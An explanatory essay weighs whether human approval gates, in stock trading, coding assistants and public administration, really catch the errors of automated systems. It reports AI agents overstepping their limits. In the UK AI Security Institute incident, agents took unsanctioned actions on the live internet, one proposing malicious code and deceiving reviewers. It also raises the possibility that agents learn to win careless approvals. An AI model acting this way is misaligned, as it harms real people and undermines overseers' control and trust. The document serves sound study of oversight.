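# Whether human approval gates provide effective oversight of automated decision systems

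## What a human approval gate is and how to judge it

A human approval gate is a step at which an automated system's proposed action waits until a person approves or rejects it. For example, a trader may have to confirm a large sale before it goes to the stock exchange, a programmer may have to approve a command before a coding assistant runs it, and a benefits official may have to sign a refusal drafted by software. Regulators and companies treat these gates as a safeguard against automated mistakes. How well the gates work depends on what the person sees, how many requests arrive and how many of those requests are harmful.

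The systems behind such gates are automated decision systems. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system qualifies if it assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. It can use fixed rules or machine learning. Software that only scores or summarises a case for an officer can also qualify. Software that only applies a legal age limit or does a simple cost calculation does not, because neither task involves judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers systems with and without artificial intelligence.

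### The path of a stock order

Suppose an investment fund uses a program to work out what to sell. The fund should sell 2,000 shares of a company today, but a fault in the data makes the program calculate 20,000.

An order of this kind starts with a trader or an algorithm and enters an order management system, the software a trading firm uses to create and track orders. Pre-trade controls check its price, size and value against set limits before it reaches a trading venue, usually an exchange. Large firms put more software between the order management system and the venue. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces this longer chain at Citigroup's London broker. A trader there could send orders from the order management system to a trading algorithm, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. A smart order router then sent the child orders to exchanges.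 Controls ran in the order management system and again around the algorithm, so one order could go through several checks, only some of which involved a person.

Pre-trade controls can be hard or soft. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, defines both in its *Final Notice* (2024) to the same broker. Both block an order that crosses a threshold, but the individual trader can override only a soft block. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, adds that soft thresholds should be lower than hard ones, so that the warning comes first. It also recommends that an override take some active effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

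If the fund's broker has a soft block at 10,000 shares, the mistaken order triggers a warning, but the trader can still send it. The soft block is therefore a small human approval gate. A hard block at the same level is not, because it stops the order whatever the trader decides.

### Four arrangements

An advisory-only system recommends an action but leaves a person to decide on it and carry it out. The fund's program displays "sell 20,000", and the trader decides whether to sell and types in the order. The trader has to look at the number at least once to type it, but a trader who trusts the program may still copy the mistake.

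In a human-approved system the program fills in the stock, the quantity, the price and the timing, and then waits. One click sends the order. The trader has the same formal power as before, but agreeing to a finished order takes much less thought than composing one. (ESMA draws the boundary of "algorithmic trading" between these two arrangements, so a trader's authorisation does not take an order outside it.)

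A firm can also let the program send each order immediately while a trader watches and can cancel it. The order then goes ahead unless the trader intervenes. The bluntest form of this power is a kill switch, which cancels all of a system's live orders at once. If the trader takes ten minutes to notice an extra zero in a sell order, cancelling it won't reverse the sales already made.

The remaining arrangement is automatic action within fixed limits. The program sends any order of up to 10,000 shares and a hard block rejects anything larger, both without human review. The block stops the order for 20,000 shares, but a mistaken order for 9,000 shares instead of 900 goes through. People use their judgment earlier, when they set the limit and when they give release approval, which is authorisation of the whole system before it goes into use.

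Legal text on Washington State agencies, collected by the US privacy group EPIC, defines an "automated final decision system" separately from an "automated support decision system". In practice, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can erase the distinction between advice and automation. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations treat the system as if it were acting on its own. On that view, the fund's system is in effect automated when its trader copies "20,000" without thinking.

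### The parts of a gate

An action may trigger a gate because of its size, as with a soft block, or its kind. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, would require approval where even a small chance of error is too much, such as for a large, irreversible financial transaction. Anthropic, another AI company, sorts actions more finely in Claude Code, a programming assistant that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that requires no check for reading and searching files, or for edits inside the user's own project, which the user can review later. A classifier, here an AI model that allows or blocks each action, examines most of the rest. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks for the user's input.

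When the trigger is too broad, requests pile up and cause approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention as they answer one similar request after another.

An approval gate's effectiveness also depends on what the screen shows. A box that reads "Sell 20,000 shares?" gives the trader almost no basis for judging the order. If it also says that the fund usually sells about 2,000, the mistake is easy to see. Shavit and colleagues regard providing this context as the key difficulty with approval, since the person needs enough of it to understand the action's consequences and has less time to absorb it when many decisions are waiting.

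The FCA's account of Citigroup's order management system shows how much screen design can matter. As of May 2022, soft blocks were triggered by a basket of shares worth more than $100 million, any single item above $50 million, or any item larger than 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume. One pop-up box listed all the hard and soft warnings together, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could continue without scrolling down. The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", so a trader who doubted one line out of several hundred could not use it to hold that line and release the others. A second box then showed the number of orders and, usually, their total value, and asked for an "OK". The PRA concluded that traders could click through the warnings "with ease".

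A gate also needs a default for when nobody answers. In a true gate, the action keeps waiting or lapses. If the order goes through when a timer runs out, the firm has built automatic trading with a chance to object. A gate can also have a minimum review time. Shavit and colleagues raise this idea as a way to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", and suggest that AI agents could "time out" at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises them. Traders may not welcome a compulsory pause, since the price can move while the order waits.

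The approver must be able to refuse, which takes more than a reject button. The EDPS takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: the system provides a means to intervene, and the operator has the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. An operator whose targets reward speed may meet the first three conditions and still approve too readily. California's privacy regulator has written a similar standard into law. As the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the rule, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

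Finally, a gate should record what the approver saw, what they decided and how long they took. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a ledger of an agent's actions in any case, as a lighter measure than approval. At a gate, an investigator also needs a copy of the approver's screen to tell whether the approver was careless or never had the information.

### Three purposes that a signature can serve

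Most people who defend human approval expect it to catch errors. A sign-off, meaning one act of approval at a gate, can also assign responsibility by attaching a name to a decision. Organisations sometimes present it as protection for the person affected, who may want to contest the decision. Shavit and colleagues, following Crootof and colleagues, note that a person may be in the process for reasons other than reliability, such as settling liability or preserving human dignity.

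A control can easily serve some of these purposes and not others. A trader who clicks "OK" on every order catches no errors, but the firm and its regulator still have someone to hold responsible. The EDPS warns against blaming the operator by default when systems fail, because this draws attention away from badly set alerts and poor procedures. A hard block can stop a ruinous order without anyone's approval, and responsibility then rests with the people who set the limit or failed to set one.

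Contesting a decision is even further removed from approving it. Someone who has been refused a benefit needs an explanation and a reviewer who can change the outcome. The official's earlier sign-off provides neither, because it came before the applicant knew of the refusal and without any facts the applicant might have added. The Government of Canada accordingly lists recourse as a duty separate from ensuring quality. In California, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the human reviewer of an appealed decision must have the authority to change it. Trading is a convenient place to study error-catching by itself because a share order has no applicant waiting for an answer.

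### Counting what a gate stops

When the purpose is to catch errors, a gate is effective to the extent that it prevents harm that would occur without it. The EDPS similarly defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

The comparison has to leave everything else in place. If a hard block would have rejected the order for 20,000 shares anyway, a trader who also refuses it has prevented nothing extra. The size of the harm prevented also matters, because refusing one ruinous order can prevent more harm than refusing a hundred trivial ones. The EDPS also observes that organisations may test their software less thoroughly when they expect people to catch the defects. When that happens, some of the errors the gate stops would not have existed without it.

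Judging an approval gate depends mainly on three proportions. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a check stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. The following three cases would each lead an approver to accept 970 of 1,000 requests and reject 30.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful ones stopped | Catch rate | Harmless ones stopped | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
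|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect approver | 30 | 30 | 100% | 0 of 970 | 0% | 97% |
| Careful approver | 10 | 9 | 90% | 21 of 990 | 2.1% | 97% |
| Useless approver | 10 | 0 | 0% | 30 of 990 | 3.0% | 97% |

An approval rate of 97% is thus compatible with a flawless gate and with a worthless one. The careful approver's row also shows what a low base rate does. Of the 30 refusals, 21 are mistakes, although the approver is right about nearly every request. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same catch rate would prevent about one harm where it now prevents nine, with the false alarms barely changed. (Whether the harm prevented justifies the delay and the wrongly stopped orders is a further calculation.)

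In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues for replacing most permission prompts with its classifier. It reports that users approve 97% of the prompts and infers that many users are clicking by reflex. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if so, attentive users would also approve most of them. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they are willing to push back. But users may reject a plan over taste or direction, and unwelcome plans may be far more common than dangerous commands.

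The same proportions apply to automatic checks, where the trade-off is easy to see. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick filter, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter has flagged. In tests Anthropic reported when it introduced the classifier, the filter alone caught about 93% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped its instructions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but lowered the catch rate to 83%.

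Measuring a person's catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, so Anthropic planted some. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Unlike the 97%, the testers' low catch rate is evidence of inattention. The experiment doesn't measure their false-alarm rate, though, and it doesn't measure the base rate of harmful requests in ordinary work, because Anthropic chose how many dangerous commands to plant.

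## The case for requiring human approval

Working out what to do and doing it are separate steps, so a programmer can automate the first and leave the second to a person. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) bases an argument about AI safety on this. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. According to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, the essay became the most-upvoted article its forum had ever published.

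### A program that only displays its answer

Karnofsky distinguishes software "tools", which present a result for a person to use or ignore, from "agents", which act on their own calculations. His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

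Both start with the same step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A." A tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In most or all modern software, programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it.
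2. A program that only displays its calculation has no instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect it to mislead the user.
3. The user can therefore inspect a plan and drop it before anything happens.
4. So an advanced AI would be much safer as a tool than as an agent, and still extremely useful.

Karnofsky considers the objection that a program may need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replies that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can display what to collect and why, and people can stop reviewing particular kinds of collection once experience shows that they work as intended. Another objection is that competitors would build agents anyway. He answers that the remedy is security measures against unsafe agents.

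The argument directly supports advisory-only systems. A human-approved system keeps part of the separation, because the program contains the instruction to execute an action but cannot run it until a person approves. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents inside companies, describes this as separating an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it.

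The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Anyone can see when a route to the airport goes the wrong way. But if a plan is long and the user doesn't understand the subject, following it line by line produces much the same result as letting the program execute it, only more slowly.

### Four reasons to put a person before the action

Defenders of approval also offer reasons that do not depend on how the software works inside.

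| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A system works from the data and rules it has. Some decisions turn on other facts, which a person may know. | A person should be able to stop the action. |
| Irreversibility | People can correct a reversible mistake afterwards. Only a check beforehand helps with an irreversible one. | Irreversible actions should wait for a person. |
| Responsibility | Someone must answer for a harmful outcome. Software can't, but a person who had the power to refuse can. | A named person should authorise the action. |
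| Respect | A serious decision about someone is a judgment on them. People are owed judgment by a fellow human being. | A person should make the decision. |

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) illustrates the argument from context with a medical case. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That is reasonable for most patients, but a practising Jehovah's Witness may refuse transfusions. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment. Testing the program on ordinary cases might never reveal the problem, because the program works as designed.

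People may also catch plain errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse claimants of fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not check, then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

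Review probably accounts for only part of the gap, because the cases with a reviewer probably differed from the others to begin with. If the system accused 1,000 people, 930 of them wrongly, reviewers could let only about 55 wrong accusations through to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44% while keeping all 70 correct ones. They would have to catch 94% of the wrong accusations, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

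The argument from irreversibility has shaped several designs for AI agents. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a "commitment pause" before an agent makes a binding commitment or a high-impact change. The agent prepares everything, states exactly what it will do and what will change, and asks for approval. A general "are you sure?" would not be enough, because the user should be authorising something specific.

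*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an assistant that browses the web, handles files and writes code. An AI model decides when the assistant needs the user's approval. The model's instructions require approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but not for an ordinary web search. When unsure, the model should ask. This spares the user trivial requests, but the user never gets to review a harmful action that the model mistakes for a harmless one.

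For assigning responsibility, an approval gate's record matters as much as the pause it creates before an action. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for running AI agents that would store who confirmed an action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the rules applied. An investigator could then trace a harmful payment to the manager who authorised it.

A record of who was responsible can still name the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues describe a collision involving the US Navy destroyer *McCain*, whose steering could pass from one control station to another. The on-screen notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences. The premise that a person "had the power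 to refuse" therefore holds only if that person knew there was something to refuse.

The argument from respect comes mainly from law, and European data-protection rules reflect a version of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, argues that those who judge should also be open to judgment. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, ties this idea to democracy, on the grounds that the rule of law requires that anyone who dispenses justice could also be subject to the laws they apply. Unlike a program that calculates a sentence, a judge can imagine being a defendant and might one day become one.

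People seem to care whether a human makes the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which legal decisions appeared less legitimate the more AI was involved. They also warn that a person's presence can make a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons that person gives are inaccurate.

### A malicious contribution that a reviewer refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that AI agents had acted without authorisation during an evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the evaluation, a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

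AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The most serious action involved an open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes. An agent proposed a change containing malicious code, and a human maintainer spotted the code and refused to approve the change.

The proposed change could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, so this was a real approval gate, though it belonged to the project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI therefore warns that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its investigation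 has found no resulting real-world harm.

One refusal shows that an approver can stop a harmful action even when the agent is working hard to get it accepted, but not how often approvers would succeed. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It plans to tighten controls on internet access, add monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and run extra checks that each task is solvable.

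The incident partly supports Karnofsky's argument and partly weakens it. The agents took 19 actions that a system limited to displaying proposals would have left to a person. But AISI also reports that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone and that deception emerged as it pursued its task. A model that has learned to mislead people in pursuit of a goal might also mislead them in the summary it displays, which makes Karnofsky's second premise harder to rely on than it was in 2012.

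### If the approver misses most errors

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a regulator might want a human to play, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking the blame and slowing things down. They stress that some of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and that a regulator may want a person involved even if the system performs worse as a result. Part of the case for requiring approval may therefore hold even if approvers catch very few errors.

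The argument from context would fail if people approved decisions without looking at them. A doctor who could have known about the patient's beliefs, but signs without looking, adds nothing to the program's estimate. Karnofsky's argument would also be much weaker, but it would still partly hold. Even a careless user of an advisory-only system carries out one action at a time, so the program cannot take thousands of steps that nobody sees.

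Requiring approval for irreversible actions can be worthwhile even if the approver catches few mistakes. If one in 1,000 payments of £1 million is a mistake, the money is unrecoverable and the approver notices only one mistake in ten, each approval prevents an average loss of £100. That may well justify a minute of someone's time. If the approver caught no mistakes, any remaining benefit would come from the delay. A timer could provide that delay without an approver, as long as someone who spots the mistake can still cancel the payment.

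The argument from responsibility depends less on how many errors approvers catch, since people mostly need someone to answer for the errors that got through. Still, it is fair to hold approvers responsible only if they had the information, time and authority to refuse. The argument also doesn't require a signature on every action, because the executive who set a hard block or approved the release may have had a much better chance to prevent the harm than a clerk handling the four-hundredth request of the day.

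The argument from respect depends least on accuracy. Someone who believes that only a fellow citizen may send a person to prison can hold that view even if judges make more mistakes than software. But on this view, the approver has to consider each case carefully. If an official approves a program's draft refusal without considering the applicant's case, no human being has judged the applicant, even if the refusal is correct.

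### What lawmakers have asked for

The European Union's AI Act relies chiefly on people to catch problems. Its human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely, for example with a "stop" button. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

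Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this double check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.)

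Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of this wording, which places the duty on the provider even though the bias arises in the person using the system. On a narrow reading, a provider could comply by putting a warning in the instructions. Awareness is also a modest target, since an official who knows about automation bias may still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a long day. Article 14 does not specify what share of bad recommendations overseers must catch, or require providers to measure it.

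None of these duties binds anyone yet. The EU had planned to apply them from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

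On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham's immediate worry was AI that improves itself without human direction.

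The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Approval gates are one way to meet that standard. Close monitoring with a kill switch is another, provided someone notices the problem in time. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI, which briefed Burnham on the risks, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

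## The case that approval gives false assurance, and what critics would do instead

Most laws that require human oversight, including Article 14 of the AI Act, rest on the assumption that people can provide it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't, and that requiring them to try can make matters worse. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world and compared what they require of people with research on how people use automated advice.

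### What 41 policies ask of people

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data-protection law does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid because, read literally, it doesn't apply to a system with even a nominal human step. This gives an agency a reason to add someone who clicks "approve". The restriction also changes little in criminal courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already.

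According to Green, people who have real power to refuse a system's recommendations tend to use it badly, following poor recommendations and overriding good ones. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges receive a computer-generated risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The judges frequently override recommendations to release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

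None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" involvement, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information for themselves. Article 14 now requires much the same. Green answers that judges can already override the system, that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

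The 41 documents show what policymakers want. Green's evidence on human performance comes from other people's experiments and field studies. Most of those concern systems that only give advice, so they bear less directly on systems that prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. Green also reports an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. The research he cites supports the claim that people are unreliable overseers, which is weaker than the claim that they are useless.

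### How a weak check can do harm

Green argues that a useless approval check does more than waste time, because officials rely on it and adopt software they would otherwise have to fix or reject.

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it let judges consult the program when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A score is useful only if it can change sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes, and telling judges to use discretion doesn't improve it.

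A simple calculation supports Green's view that a sufficiently bad system needs repair or removal rather than a reviewer. Detroit police arrested a man after their facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person, and their chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives rejected nine out of ten wrong matches and accepted every correct one, they would accept four correct matches and about ten wrong ones out of every 100. Roughly 70% of the matches they accepted would still be wrong.

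The Detroit case is also Green's main example of blame moving downwards. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they deployed a poorly tested tool, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against "scapegoating" the person in the process, since the causes of failure are often outside that person's control.

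Requiring a signature does not mean that only the signatory can be held responsible, though. The UK regulators addressed their notices about the Citigroup order to the firm, even though a trader had clicked through the warnings. Whether approval shields senior people depends partly on whom legal authorities pursue.

### Make the agency prove that its oversight works

Green would replace a general duty to include a person with a two-stage process. In the first stage, a government agency would have to justify its system in writing before using it. Green would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the software's role would depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgment and how well the software has done in rigorous, open tests.

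| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green is therefore willing to leave some decisions almost entirely to software, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. Checking whether an order exceeds 10,000 shares would clearly be one of these decisions.

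If people and software will share a decision, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that people could provide the oversight expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In Green's survey, no policy required tests of people and software together before deployment.

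In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council discusses a department's report at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the US "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

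The proposal reverses the burden of proof by requiring an agency to assume that its reviewers will fail until it has evidence that they won't. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly proposes that organisations using AI should have to test their reviewers' power to intervene, not just report that reviewers exist. Each safety-critical decision would have a minimum review budget, and reviewers would have access to the original evidence.

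Institutional review has weaknesses. A council may take months to consider a system that its supplier updates every few weeks. If small updates are not reviewed, the system in use can gradually diverge from the one the council approved. Green concedes that getting the public properly involved is still an "open challenge".

Review can also become a formality, since an agency could commission a flattering study as easily as it could appoint a compliant approver. The AI Act already includes a form of review called conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the design of these assessments, and of the technical standards behind them, risks shifting regulatory power to private actors.

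Still, a council has some advantages over a clerk with hundreds of requests to answer. It can spend weeks on one system, and outsiders can dispute a published catch rate.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

Green focused mainly on software that scores people or recommends a decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the overseer's job even harder.

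Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they complete. They build the agent around its own processing, and the user sees whatever that produces, including long passages of reasoning, plans, calls to other software and edits to files, faster than most people can read it. Someone who wanted help with a task must now judge whether each step is correct, safe and allowed. The screen may not show even basic information, such as why the agent changed its plan.

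Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who leaves the coding to an agent gets less practice and becomes less familiar with the code that needs review. Experienced programmers start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never learn enough to notice a mistake.

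Training could make the problem worse. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approvals will teach the agent to produce more of whatever that user accepted, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Over time, the agent would get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not shown that it is happening.

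The critics' evidence on fading skills is suggestive but mostly indirect. It includes programmers' accounts of losing concentration and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how the share of dangerous actions an approver catches changes over months of reviewing. Only a large fall in that share would matter at a gate like the one Anthropic tested, where people already missed most dangerous commands.

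### Bainbridge's operators

The worry about fading skills is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in factories, power stations and aircraft. In the plants she wrote about, a machine handled normal running and a human operator took over when something went wrong.

An operator who controls a process by hand learns how it behaves and keeps its current state in mind. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture. Once the plant is automated, the same person mostly watches. Their physical skill deteriorates, they find it harder to recall what they know, and they lose their detailed sense of what the plant is doing. When a fault occurs, this less practiced operator has to take unusual actions that require more skill than normal. Early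 automated plants could rely on people who had once run them manually, but later generations of operators would never have had that practice.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a company installs a computer because its decisions are better than the operator's, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

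Not all of this applies to approval gates. Bainbridge's operators had to rescue a process already running, whereas an action at a gate waits for approval before it starts. She also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which is a point in favour of a gate that sends approvers few requests and gives them time to decide.

Forcing someone to respond does not make them pay attention, even when the response takes more thought than clicking "OK". Plants often required operators to write down instrument readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

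### Automatic limits, with people around them

Another alternative is to have software enforce limits on every action, while people set the limits, approve releases and handle exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a layered version, in which people approve the system as a whole, monitor for unusual cases and decide individual cases only when the sum is large or the person affected is vulnerable.

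*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes approval of each action in an agent's long task as "impossible by construction". That goes too far, because a developer can make an agent wait for approval before every action. The obstacle is how much of the approver's time this takes. If an agent takes 300 actions and each needs 30 seconds of thought, the approver spends two and a half hours on the task, even though the agent was meant to save time.

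Some events happen too fast for a person to intervene. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and an automatic five-second halt in a key futures market helped to stop the fall. The halt needed no one's approval because its designers had foreseen that prices might move too quickly for people to respond. Bostrom uses the example to argue for "pre-installed and automatically executing safety functionality" rather than reliance on human supervision while a system runs.

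Bostrom's argument is based on speed, so it doesn't apply to a bank transfer that can wait until morning. Bainbridge had made a similar distinction in 1983. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

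Limits can also make the remaining human work easier to do attentively. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 orders, of which ten are harmful, and an automatic limit holds back nine of those and 21 harmless ones. For a person who reviews only the held orders, 30% are harmful, compared with 1% if they had to review everything. However, this review is still an approval gate, and nobody checks the tenth harmful order.

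That order shows the main weakness of limits: they stop only what someone foresaw. Bostrom draws a related lesson from the flash crash. The program that set off the selling treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That assumption is normally sensible, but the program kept acting on it after it had stopped being true. Assumptions behind a safety limit can fail in the same way. Bainbridge likewise held that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, which is why plants need operators to fill the gaps. Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is worse with agents, because developers design them to be flexible and nobody can list everything they might do.

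An organisation can partly answer this objection by listing permitted actions instead of forbidden ones and holding back everything else. The system then stops unforeseen kinds of action by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what can happen "without additional authorization" and directing people's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. But many unforeseen actions are harmless, and if a person has to sort them, a long enough queue will bring back approval fatigue. A harmful action can also fall within the permitted limits, such as a mistaken order for 9,000 shares when the limit is 10,000.

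### Bad gates or bad design?

Defenders of approval can reply that much of the evidence comes from badly built gates, such as Citigroup's crowded pop-up box. A failure there is weak evidence that an approver would miss a single unusual order on a clear screen.

Crootof and colleagues develop this reply for regulators, who they say often deploy humans "sloppily". They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into the trap by adding a person to make up for something software does badly, without asking how the two will work together. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole arrangement, including its screens, staffing and training, and they look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for successful examples.

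Mitchell and colleagues also want to repair oversight rather than abolish it. Among other measures, they suggest that approvers record their own view before seeing the agent's, that employers plant known errors to test whether approvers are paying attention, and that nobody approve work they benefit from.

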